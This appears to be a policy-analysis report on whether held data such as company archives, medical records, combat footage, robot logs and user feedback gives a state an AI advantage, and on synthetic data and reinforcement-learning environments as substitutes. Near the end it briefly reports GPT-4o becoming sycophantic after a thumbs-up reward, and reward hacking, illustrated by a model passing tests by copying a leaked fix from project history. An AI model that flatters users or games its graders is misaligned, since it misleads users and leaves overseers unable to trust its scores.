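Bloomberg is an older example of a company that trained a model on its own archive and soon lost its lead to a general model. In 2023 the company, which sells financial data and news, trained the 50-billion-parameter BloombergGPT on text that was about half financial. The model beat open models of similar size on financial tasks, by the widest margin on tests that Bloomberg had built from its own work.

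Later that year, researchers from Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan gave OpenAI's GPT-4 several of the same public tests. GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT on most of them without special training in finance. On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people and companies.

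GPT-4's lead over BloombergGPT on public financial tests is poor evidence about two states with equal compute, though people often cite it as proof that proprietary data doesn't matter. By the usual rule, training BloombergGPT took about 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, more than 100 times as many. Even if Bloomberg's data had been worth a 50-fold increase in compute, it would not have made up the difference. BloombergGPT's training data was also less proprietary than its name suggests, since most of the financial text came from web pages and Bloomberg's own articles supplied less than 1% of all tokens. The public tests also left out the company's internal tasks, where its archive should have helped most.

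The comparison does show how quickly a specialist model can fall behind a general one when compute is growing several times a year. *Building Models of Neurological Language* (2025) describes a similar case in medicine. A group of neurologists and engineers had planned a model for neurology but expected its advantage to be gone by the time it was ready, so they decided to connect a general model to a curated medical database instead.

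### Battlefield and classified data

Ukraine's combat data is probably the clearest example of state-held data that no other country can reproduce. In January 2026 the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies would be able to train AI on it (The Independent, *Ukraine offers valuable wartime combat data to allies*). The system for sharing it opened in March. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that the data includes millions of annotated frames, which are video images with the objects marked, and that eligible allies and Ukrainian companies can use it for semi-autonomous weapons. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that the data is meant for training drone software, including systems that can steer to a target without a pilot.

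Ukraine lets partners train models on its data while keeping control of it. Reuters quotes Fedorov as describing a platform where partners do not receive the sensitive data itself, so an ally might get a better drone model but not the footage used to train it.

Ukraine's combat drone footage probably offers a large training benefit, because public footage contains few camouflaged vehicles filmed from a damaged drone in bad weather, and staging such scenes on a training ground is expensive and never quite realistic. But neither Ukraine nor its partners appear to have published a comparison of the same drone software trained with and without the data. The benefit may also fade as both armies change their equipment and tactics, in which case steady access would be worth more than a large stock of old footage. These models recognise objects and steer drones, so their results are not evidence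 about general-purpose language models.

Even less is public about classified archives. Some of the Genesis Mission's scientific models may be trained on classified data, since the rules on classified information apply to its data platform. No public result shows what classified data adds to a model, and any internal results are probably classified too.

A model can memorise passages from its training data and repeat them when prompted in the right way. An intelligence agency would therefore have to treat a model trained on its secret reports as secret, and could not release it to hospitals, companies or most of its own government. State A might then have a secret model for a few thousand cleared users, while everyone else uses a model no better than State B's.

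### Narrow gains and general ability

All the gains above are on tasks that closely resemble the records. Police video helped companies build facial recognition software, and medical notes from New York helped a model predict what would happen to patients in New York and Boston.

Even within one hospital, how much training on one task helps with another depends on the model and on which task is used for training. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Lang1-1B only on readmissions, its scores on the other four hospital tasks also rose. Training it on deaths helped it predict length of stay, but training it on length of stay did not help it predict deaths. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on all five tasks together made its performance worse.

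Nobody seems to have tested whether such records improve mathematics, programming or argument. Lang1 got better at answering science questions during pre-training, but half of its training data was public web text, which would have had that effect anyway. The closest result for a general model comes from Fan and colleagues, who removed restricted websites from the training data and found no loss on general benchmarks but some loss of medical knowledge.

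Medical records might still improve the strongest models at diagnosis. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tested ten models, including leading proprietary ones, on invented patient histories that physicians had checked. None came close to a perfect score on any task. Generally capable models ranked higher overall, but the top scores were close together, and recent improvements in general ability had not made the best models measurably better at diagnosis. If more public text and compute have stopped helping, real cases with confirmed diagnoses might still help. The benchmark can't confirm this guess, because its patients are synthetic and none of its models had trained on a national archive.

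The parts of an archive that contain reasoning, such as tax inspectors' memos, may be an exception, but this is untested. The hospital experiments are a poor guide because they used the notes to predict outcomes, not to teach the model how a good doctor works through a difficult case.

### Training on records or supplying them at use

Much of what people want from an archive is a fact about one case, and to find it a model only needs to be given the right file. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports tests of 14 general models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 breast cancer patients. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 95.3% of the time, and a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters reached 95.1%. Neither had trained on that hospital's notes, and the web has relatively little Finnish text. The weakest model mentioned, with 7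 billion parameters, got 50.4%, so general ability made a large difference. A better general model would improve this result more easily than a better archive would.

Predictions are harder to get this way, because they depend on what happened to thousands of other patients, and one patient's file doesn't contain that information. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models with 345 million parameters, trained on clinical text, substantially outperformed much larger general models that had only a prompt and a few examples. The general models of that time were far weaker than today's, but newer results also favor training on clinical records. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), researchers turned the notes in MIMIC-III into questions about what would happen next, with answers from later notes. A model fine-tuned on these questions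 clearly beat its own untuned version and slightly beat GPT-5.

A small win over GPT-5 is weaker evidence of the archive's value than it first appears, because GPT-5 was given the patient's notes but had no way to look up how similar patients had fared. Similarly, in the NYU Langone comparison, DeepSeek R1 was given one note and no history of which claims the insurers had refused. A hospital that wanted good predictions from a general model would give it a search tool over hundreds of thousands of past cases with their outcomes. It could also give the model access to a small statistical predictor, such as the decision trees that won the Dutch competition. The published comparisons test training on an archive against having no archive at all. They don't test a general model with access to the archive, which is the option State A would be most likely to choose.

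Searching records instead of training on them lets an agency correct or delete a file with immediate effect and check each user's permissions before releasing a document. That makes search attractive for medical and classified material, where privacy rules or secrecy hinder training. Training is better when the pattern is spread over too many cases to read, or when answers must be fast and use little compute. tEHR took 301 milliseconds per patient, while a small model that read the medical codes directly took 8.8.

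Searching past records for each question takes compute, which matters when compute is equal. If a general model with 100 billion active parameters read 20,000 tokens of past cases per question, it would use 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations each time, at two operations per parameter and token. A million questions a day would take 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, twice what NYU Langone used to train Lang1-1B. For a prediction that a hospital makes about every patient, training a small specialist once takes much less compute than search, but search takes less for unusual questions.

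NYU Langone or a similar owner could settle most of this with records it already has. It would take one strong general model and the cases from a single recent year, hide their outcomes, and compare four arrangements:

- the model with only the patient's own file
- the model with the file, a search tool over earlier cases and their outcomes, and software for statistics
- the model after full fine-tuning on the earlier outcomes
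- the model after further pre-training on the whole archive, followed by the same fine-tuning

If the second arrangement did as well as the fourth, State A would gain nothing by training on its archive. If the fourth did clearly better, that would mean the model had learned something from the notes that it could not look up. General tests, such as mathematics, would show whether any of that learning helped with other tasks. The owner should then repeat the third and fourth arrangements with records from a hospital in another country. If the scores stayed about the same, State B could match the gain with its own patients' files.

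## Data from factories, vehicles, robots and AI products in use

Some records exist only because someone has used a machine or program, such as a robot's log of a cup it dropped or a programmer's correction to code that an AI assistant suggested. Hospital notes and tax files, by contrast, accumulate whether or not anyone trains a model on them. The data flywheel that Chinese officials hope for depends on records created through use.

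### The deployment loop

Suppose a company installs 100 parcel-sorting robots in a warehouse. Their cameras and joint sensors record every attempt to pick up a parcel. Engineers retrain the robots' model on the failures, and the company wins orders from other warehouses because the new version works better.

Most products improve when engineers study their faults, so one turn of this loop is not unusual. The loop gives a country a lasting advantage only if each turn produces enough new data to make the next at least as useful. That may not happen if the customer won't let the records leave the building, or if nobody noted which attempts succeeded. Two makes of robot may also record their movements in formats that engineers can't combine. Even usable records may contain little that is new, because a model learns almost nothing from the ten-thousandth successful grasp of the same box.

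In Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*, Xi Yue, co-founder of the Chinese robot maker Robotera, says that a robot should reach about 70 out of 100 before developers put it to work for customers, and that real work can then raise it to 90 or more. These are a founder's rough figures, but a threshold like this is probably the best reason to expect a data advantage to compound. A company gets records from customers only after its robots pass the threshold, and then gets them every day, so a small lead in quality could become a large lead in data.

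### Luong's two loops

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a research paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gives the fullest version of the argument for China. In the first loop, which is digital, Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights (parameter values), developers around the world adapt them, and the laboratories build on one another's work. By the end of 2025, developers had uploaded more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models to the sharing site Hugging Face.

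The second loop is the flywheel in factories, warehouses and robots. Small specialised models connect the two loops. A factory can adapt a free model to inspect its products within days and run it on cheap hardware, so American controls on advanced chips barely affect this kind of use. Luong concludes that China's advantage could compound independently of the race to build frontier models.

If two states have equal compute, the point about chips no longer applies, leaving the claim that industrial records improve models in ways that neither web pages nor synthetic data can. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong that used data from its cameras to improve automated inspection. This cut its equipment repair rate by 20% and saved just over 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. The example shows that one round of collecting data and improving the system benefited one factory. It doesn't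 show a second round of improvement, or any gain for a model that does other work.

Developers of open-weight models get less data from use than download counts suggest. When a Japanese company runs Qwen on its own computers, Alibaba doesn't see what the staff ask or which answers they correct. Alibaba can study the modified versions that people upload, but so can its American rivals.

China's enormous stock of industrial robots is less useful for training AI than one might expect from its size. According to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, most of these robots are fixed machines built for a single purpose. A welding arm that follows the same path all day, for example, produces data that hardly varies.

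Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a congressional committee in April that American firms such as Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind were making best-in-class robot models, and that the industry widely regards Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in self-driving. He said China had the advantage in building robots in large numbers. The American lead in robot models suggests that China's manufacturing base had not yet given its developers much better data.

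Cars may be the better test, since they have been sending recordings to their makers for years. Tesla has millions of cars on the road and Waymo has only thousands, yet Waymo was the first of the two to run a large driverless taxi service, so a bigger fleet evidently wasn't enough. The comparison is rough, because Waymo's cars also carry laser sensors and rely on detailed maps.

### China's robot training centres

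Few robots do useful work yet, so China produces much of their data in training centres, where people wearing virtual-reality headsets or motion-capture suits guide robots through tasks while sensors record the movements. This data is commissioned rather than collected from robots in use, and any state can pay for it. Its purpose is to make robots capable enough for deployment to begin.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, counted more than 70 open centres at the end of June 2026 and another 46 in construction or planning. eWeek's *China Opens 'Robot Schools' to Prepare Humanoids for Work, Home Tasks* reports 24 in full operation at the end of 2025, though the two counts may use different definitions. One centre in Beijing covers 10,000 square metres and has full-size copies of 16 settings, according to the Beijing government's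 *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025). Most centres have roughly 100 robots, so the open ones may have about 7,000 in total.

CAICT expects the centres' combined output for 2026 to be on the order of 10 million hours, but warns that recorded hours are not the same as trainable hours. Reported deliveries are far smaller. Yicai Global reports that the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which has more than 150 robots, has delivered nearly 30,000 hours to outside clients.

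Much of this effort is wasted. CAICT finds that centres across the country record the same easy tasks, such as folding clothes and tidying tables, while few attempt harder ones, such as taking tangled wet washing out of a machine and hanging it up. Centres also use different sensors, sampling rates and definitions of success. A model trained on one robot's data often performs much worse on another robot. Nearly every company prefers to build its own data factory and keep its methods secret rather than pool its data with others. When Alibaba's Qwen team checked whether the commands in a public Chinese dataset matched the movements that followed, 81% of the records from one type of robot arm failed.

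Records from robots at work are even scarcer. China shipped 14,400 humanoid robots in 2025, about 80% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026). It shipped another 23,000 in the first half of 2026. In The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*, the manager of a data-collection centre says that fewer than 5% of those 23,000 can do practical tasks on a production line. He blames a shortage of the kind of data his centre produces.

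The first class at a robot school in Hangzhou had 30 robots, and four had been put to work after more than two months, according to Guangming Online's *Out of the robot classroom* (2026). One inspects a Nestlé workshop, another guides visitors round a museum, a third gives tours of the robot school, and the fourth plays the piano in South Korea.

### How much robots need

CAICT repeats an estimate of how much data robots would need for a breakthrough like ChatGPT's. The estimate assumes a model with 55 billion parameters and the usual 20 tokens per parameter, which comes to 1.1 trillion tokens. If a robot produces 3 tokens eight times a second, for two hours a day and 300 days a year, it produces about 52 million tokens a year. At that rate, 21,200 robots would take one year to produce the total, or about 12.7 million hours of operation.

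The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from text and could be badly wrong for movement. Epic's medical models, for example, worked best with about 1,700. Still, the estimate shows a large difference between robotics and language. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, such a model would take about 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly a thousandth of what State A uses for its language model. Data would be the scarce input for robots, and equal compute would do little to make up for a lack of it.

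Money would do more. CAICT cites a cost of about 275 yuan ($41), including equipment, labour and premises, for each usable hour of data from people operating real robots at scale. At that price, 12.7 million hours would cost about $520 million. Depue estimates that AI companies already spend more than ten times that on data vendors each year. State B would pay higher wages than China does and would need time to train the operators, but it wouldn't need China's factories.

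### How robot performance grows with data

*GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026), from the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot, describes a model that first predicts how a scene should look a moment later and then computes the movement that leads there. The team trained versions of the model on 300 to 30,000 hours of data. They tested each on 100 real tasks without fine-tuning for any of them, using rooms, lighting and objects that were not in the training data.

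With 100 times as much data, the success rate on one type of robot rose from 17.1% to 44.1%. On a second type, which supplied less than 2% of the data, it rose from 13.4% to 31.1%, so most of that gain probably came from other robots' data. Success on a skill correlated strongly (0.80) with how well the training data covered it, which suggests that the duplicated towel-folding data was of little use. The experiment did not compare versions at equal compute, so it can't be used to calculate a compute multiplier.

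Older and smaller experiments found similar curves. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) used a dataset of 217 everyday tasks and fitted this formula:

gap to a perfect score = β × (number of demonstrations)<sup>α</sup>

Here α is negative, so the gap shrinks as demonstrations are added. The fit was very close, provided the tasks stayed varied. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) also reports that performance kept improving with more data, for a model trained on about 20,000 hours from nine kinds of robot.

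Curves of this shape are evidence against the idea that an early lead grows by itself. If the 27-point gain in *GE-Act 2.0* was spread evenly, each tenfold increase in data added 13.5 points and each doubling about 4. Suppose both states add 3,000 hours a year, and State A starts nine years earlier. After its tenth year, State A has 30,000 hours to State B's 3,000 and leads by 13.5 points. Four years later it has 42,000 to State B's 15,000, and its lead has shrunk to 6 points, although the gap is still 27,000 hours.

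If both stocks grow faster, doubling every year, and State B starts one year late, State A always has twice as many hours and stays about 4 points ahead. The lead would grow only if better robots won State A so many extra customers that the ratio between the two stocks kept rising. Thresholds like Xi's could make the ratio rise for a while.

These sums concern average success on unfamiliar tasks, but a factory usually cares more about precision on its own tasks. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) separates breadth, the ability to cope with new objects and places, from the precision of a physical skill, and argues that improving one does not improve the other. Precision depends on data about the skill itself. Records from a production line where robots insert tiny connectors could therefore stay valuable to that line even when a rival has far more hours of general data.

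LWD, a system from AgiBot and a Shanghai research institute, offers the closest thing to a measurement of how much data from working robots improves their model. Robots send back records as they work, and the system uses them to update the model. CAICT reports that this raised the average score on the steps of long tasks by nearly 50% compared with supervised fine-tuning. But LWD changed the training method along with the data, so part of the gain may come from the method.

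### Human video, hand-held grippers and simulation

A robot company doesn't need robots for most of its early training data. *EgoScale* (2026), by a team at Nvidia, tested training on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands. Error in predicting the people's movements fell by almost exactly the same amount with each doubling of the data. After post-training, the robot also did better on real tasks when its model had been trained on more human video. The paper reports no sign of diminishing returns, which must mean that the gain from each doubling had not shrunk, because each further hour still reduced error by less than the one before.

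Another method is to give people a hand-held gripper that resembles a robot's hand and records its own movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of data collected this way. CAICT reports that Tsinghua University's RDT2, trained on more than 10,000 hours of household data from such grippers, could control new types of robot without further training. The data is also cheap, at around 100 yuan an hour for simple tasks.

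These methods weaken the link between a country's own factories and its data. The American company Human Archive has signed up more than 120 Indian businesses whose workers wear cameras and sensor gloves, according to CAICT. Generalist AI, also American, trained its GEN-1 model on over 500,000 hours of real-world data, which shows that a company can collect data on this scale without having China's industrial base at home. The company reports 99% success on tasks such as folding T-shirts and packing phones, but the tests were too different to compare this figure with AgiBot's 44%.

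Simulation replaces real data very well for walking and running, where a program can calculate how a robot's legs meet the ground. Handling cloth or tangled cables is much harder to simulate. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025), Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues trained a robot arm and a humanoid on mixtures of real and simulated demonstrations. Adding the simulated demonstrations improved performance on real tasks by an average of 38%, but the mixtures still had to include real ones.

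### Learning from users

A company can use data from customers to improve a coding assistant much more easily than it can to improve a robot. Every suggestion leaves a record, the programmer labels it by accepting or ignoring it, and one company holds all the records in one format.

Cursor, an American company that sells an AI code editor, published a measured case in September 2025. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and was handling more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trained it by reinforcement learning on users' reactions, and could release a new version and collect fresh reactions within about two hours. In the company's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence earns nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

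0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when it has at least a one-in-four chance of success. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. The model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion. Programmers probably appreciated this, but it isn't evidence that the model got better at writing difficult programs.

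User feedback can also make a model worse, because people often give high ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users and agreed with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

### Where the users are

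American companies have far more visitors to their websites. Luong gives the most visited product from each country in several categories for December 2025:

| Category | American product | Monthly visits (millions) | Chinese product | Monthly visits (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | ChatGPT | 5,700 | DeepSeek | 451 |
| Code assistant | GitHub Copilot | 304 | Comate (Baidu) | 1.9 |
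| Search | New Bing | 1,330 | Nano AI Super Search | 279 |
| Agent | GenSpark | 13.5 | Nano AI | 189 |

Web visits undercount AI use in China, where many people use AI inside phone apps. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China and 28.3% in the United States were using AI in the second half of 2025, though its coverage of China was weaker. China has about four times as many people, so these rates imply more than twice as many users in China as in the United States.

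The American companies have more users abroad than the Chinese companies do. American models received 93% of worldwide visits to chatbot sites in August 2025, according to a RAND study that Luong cites. Their records therefore cover more languages and kinds of work, but include few people in mainland China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services. Neither country has a single pool of records. OpenAI, for example, doesn't give its conversations to Google.

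### Robots, single products and frontier models

Records from coding assistants and chatbots are the most relevant to frontier models. A developer can use them to find where its model fails on real work and turn those failures into graded tasks. Simulated software tasks may teach a model many of the same things without any users. The published gains from user records are for single products, and nobody seems to have measured what these records add to general ability at equal compute.

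Robot data mostly improves robots. Luong reports that many Chinese researchers regard physical interaction as a route to general intelligence, because a model that acts in the world could learn how it works. They may be right, but so far the documented transfer is from language models to robots. The Shanghai AI Lab, for example, built a robot model on a small Qwen language model. No experiment described here shows that training on hours of towel-folding improves a model's mathematics or programming. Factory inspection records are narrower still and may have no value outside the factory.

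### What would show compounding

A company with deployed robots could test the loop by keeping the model's design and training compute fixed for several rounds. In each round, it would train one copy on the newest customer records and another on the same number of hours of commissioned data, then test both at sites that had supplied no data. If the copy trained on customer records performed better every time, and its lead did not shrink, deployment would be supplying something the company couldn't easily buy. The company would also have to show that each improvement brought in enough new customers to keep the stock of records growing at least as fast.

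The Chinese government could publish some of the necessary figures soon. Tian, of the South China Morning Post, reports that a national programme aims to have humanoid robots working regularly in a number of settings by the end of 2026, with progress reports due at the end of November. The most useful figures would show how often a person has to take over from a robot each month, and whether sites that started later improve faster than the first ones did. Faster improvement at later sites would suggest that the pooled records were helping. If robots bought by a foreign customer improved just as fast with that customer's own data, China's lead in deployment would be a much smaller advantage.

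## Whether synthetic data and reinforcement-learning environments can replace held data

A robot maker without customers can pay people to guide its robots, or simulate part of the work. Developers of language models have more options, because a model can write text and a computer can check some of it. State B could therefore spend part of its compute on generating data to replace the archive it lacks. How well this works depends on what a model would have learned from the archive, and on whether anyone can check the replacement without real records.

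### How a model makes training text

The most common method is rephrasing. A developer gives a model a real document and asks for a new version, such as an encyclopaedia article, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of a web page on the Delphi method, which the American military developed in the 1950s and 1960s. The paper's system turns the sentence about the method's origin into a question and a short answer. The new version adds no facts to the page, but a model trained on both is better prepared to answer a question about it.

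A model can also write without a source text, for example a textbook chapter on a topic from a list. All the facts and mistakes then come from the model.

In subjects with firm rules, developers can generate problems together with their answers. For example, a program can pick the factors (x − 3) and (x + 5), multiply them to get x² + 2x − 15, and use the product as the problem and the factors as the answer. It can produce a million such problems without human help.

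A model can also attempt each problem many times while a checker discards the wrong attempts. Developers then train the model on the right ones, which may include reasoning steps that no human wrote down. Results are mixed when the model must check its own answers. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports that Llama-2 improved by selecting among its own outputs, while a transformer trained on mathematics did not improve by searching for its own most probable answers.

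### Repeating a corpus or rewriting it

The easiest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text again, which works for a while. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens of web text. After enough repetitions, the models began to memorise the text and got worse at predicting pages they had not seen. Making the models larger eventually had the same effect.

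The researchers got much better results by increasing weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and makes memorising harder. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models on the same text and averaged the predictions. They estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match this method if both had unlimited compute. In a separate test, they continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Averaging models trained on 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on the full 73 billion. Compute can evidently replace some text even when nobody writes anything new, although the main experiments used models thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

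*BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, which sells data curation, compares real, repeated and synthetic text. Each model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens, and the scores are averages over 14 tests.

| Training text | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 10 billion real tokens, used twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion real tokens, used once | 46.2% |
| 10 billion real tokens, plus a model's continuations of them | 46.2% |
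| 10 billion real tokens, plus summaries | 46.7% |
| 10 billion real tokens, plus the company's own rephrasings | 50.4% |

Doubling the real text added only 0.7 points, so the shortage of text had little effect on these models' scores. DatologyAI's rephrasings beat the full real text by 4.2 points, and most of that gain must come from something other than making up for missing text. Part of it probably comes from format, since the company estimates that less than 2.7% of web text is conversational, while people mostly use models by asking them questions. The models that wrote the rephrasings had also trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and may have added knowledge that the original text lacked. DatologyAI's claim of training up to 7.7 times as fast as on ordinary web text counts only the tokens used in training, and leaves out the compute used to write them.

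Yu and Xiong tried to exclude outside knowledge by rewarding the rewriting model for staying faithful to its source. They also rewarded it for focusing on material that the model being trained had not yet learned. In one experiment, a model with 1.1 billion parameters had 2.2 billion real tokens to train on, a tenth of the efficient amount. Repeating those tokens until repetition stopped helping made the model as good as one trained once on 15.5 billion different tokens. Rewriting them raised that equivalent to 57.4 billion, or 3.7 times as many. Across their other experiments, the ratio ranged from 3.4 to 8.6.

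Training on the rewritten text gave a slightly higher average score than training on the same number of fresh tokens (55.8% against 55.6%). Fresh text did clearly better on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. The method worked almost as well when a 400-million-parameter model rewrote text for its own training, though outside models still judged the results.

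Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, found a smaller benefit with a stricter comparison. They tuned repetition and weight decay, then measured how well the model predicted ordinary web pages. Adding 32 rephrasings of every document helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text, and further rephrasings seemed unlikely to add much. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised this figure to 1.64. Inserting a model's explanations of how each part of the document led to the next raised it to 1.80. Some of the larger gains in other experiments therefore probably come from comparing rewriting with poorly tuned repetition, or from tests that resemble the rewritten text.

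*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to State B's situation, because it subtracts the compute spent on rewriting from the training budget. Each model had 5 billion real tokens and a rewriter of the same size, trained on the same text. The only outside help was 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model and used to teach the rewriter to follow instructions. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, a mixture of real and rewritten text beat the best result from real text alone. The best share of rewritten text grew with compute, from 13% to 71% for the largest model.

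In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues had plenty of real text and used an outside model to do the rewriting. The best share of rewritten text was 32% for general web text at 10<sup>22</sup> operations, but it reached 100% for mathematics and code. They think this is because the outside model had trained on better mathematics and code than the web corpus contained. Rewriting can therefore pass knowledge from a model trained on better data to a new one, but the developer of the world's best model has no better model to use for this.

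Real text remains necessary in most of these results. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times as fast as web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and textbook-style text alone was clearly worse. The web text was unfiltered, so part of the gain may just come from cleaning it up. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also found that mixtures worked best, but the best ratio changed with scale, so a ratio that suits a small model may be wrong for a frontier model.

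These gains would do little to close the gap between the two imaginary states. State B already has far more public web text than one training run uses, but it lacks the facts in the archive, and rewriting web pages won't supply them. State A could also use rewriting to turn its 625 billion tokens into several trillion, which would raise the archive's share of its training run far above 2%. Rewriting might therefore make an archive more valuable.

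### Model collapse

Critics of synthetic data often cite model collapse, in which models get worse when trained on the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning a model of 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text and having it generate a replacement for the whole dataset. The next model was trained on that replacement, and the process was repeated over several generations. Later models became clearly worse at predicting real text when none of the original text was kept, but the decline was minor when a random 10% of it was kept. In one example, a fifth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages.

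Sampling is one reason that models trained on synthetic data can lose rare cases. Suppose one hospital note in 10,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 new notes. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 37%. If that happens and the developer has thrown away the real notes, the next model's training data won't include the disease, and no later generation can recover it. The synthetic notes will still look normal because they include common illnesses.

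Keeping the old data prevents the worst of model collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that error kept growing when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but soon levelled off when the output was added to that data. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) consider a catastrophic collapse unlikely because developers keep their old data. In 28 publications, they found eight definitions of model collapse, ranging from error that grows without limit to any deterioration at all. They expect models to lose some rare cases, though they can't say how many. That loss matters more for medical files than for most web text.

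*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by contrast, concludes that mixing in synthetic data does harm unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that larger models can be harmed more. But its main comparison keeps the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. State B has no held data to use instead, so it has to choose between synthetic data, more public text, and repeating text it has already used. The rewriting experiments suggest that adding some synthetic data is often the best of these options.

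*Beyond Model Collapse* shows that a reasonably good checker can also prevent the decline. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites cases in which checked synthetic examples worked better than the full human-written dataset. However, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) uses a simple statistical model to predict that early gains will level off and may reverse unless the checker is perfectly reliable. Over many rounds, the trained model comes to share the checker's errors. State B's success with synthetic data therefore depends heavily on having good checkers. Software tests work very well as checkers for many programs, but no software can determine whether an invented patient would have recovered.

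### One task, from attempt to update

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a checker scores the model's work during training. For example, the task might be to fix a bug in an invoicing program that charges sales tax twice on refunds. The environment is a copy of the program's files, with tools for reading, editing and running them. The grader is a set of tests that the model cannot see.

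1. **Attempt.** The model tries to fix the bug 64 separate times. It chooses its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. **Grade.** The grader runs the tests on each result. Suppose 16 attempts pass and score 1, while 48 fail and score 0. The average score is 0.25.
3. **Update.** The training program works out how much better or worse than average each attempt was, and adjusts the model's parameters accordingly.

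GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, calculates this as:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation here is 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The training program makes tokens in the passing attempts more likely and tokens in the failing attempts less likely. In the next round, perhaps 20 attempts will pass.

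If all 64 attempts at a task pass, or all fail, the model has no difference between them to learn from and the compute is wasted. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, heard that developers want a success rate of at least 2 or 3% on a task. One person suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

DeepSeek made the method famous in January 2025. R1-Zero, an experimental version of its model, learned to reason without worked examples, mainly from automatic checks of its answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. A developer without an archive can collect or generate such problems.

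### Buying environments

Developers have since moved from self-contained problems to simulated workplaces. Barber and Denain describe copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal, which bankers use. In the Excel copy, a model might make a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a correct one. Code still accounts for much of the demand for environments, and demand for office work such as filing expense reports is growing quickly. Demand for mathematics may be shrinking, partly because what models learn from it carries over less well to other work, according to one founder.

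| Item | Typical price |
| --- | --- |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and rarely as much as $20,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

The market changes quickly, so some of these prices are probably out of date. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. By comparison, OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 was about $19 billion.

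The people interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. In the invoicing example, the model might search the project's history and find a later version in which a programmer had fixed the bug. It would pass every test, and the resulting training update would make it more likely to look for leaked answers next time. Removing such loopholes takes many rounds of checking. Suppliers also struggle to supervise the experts who write the tasks, some of whom may secretly use a model to do the work. One researcher said many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful.

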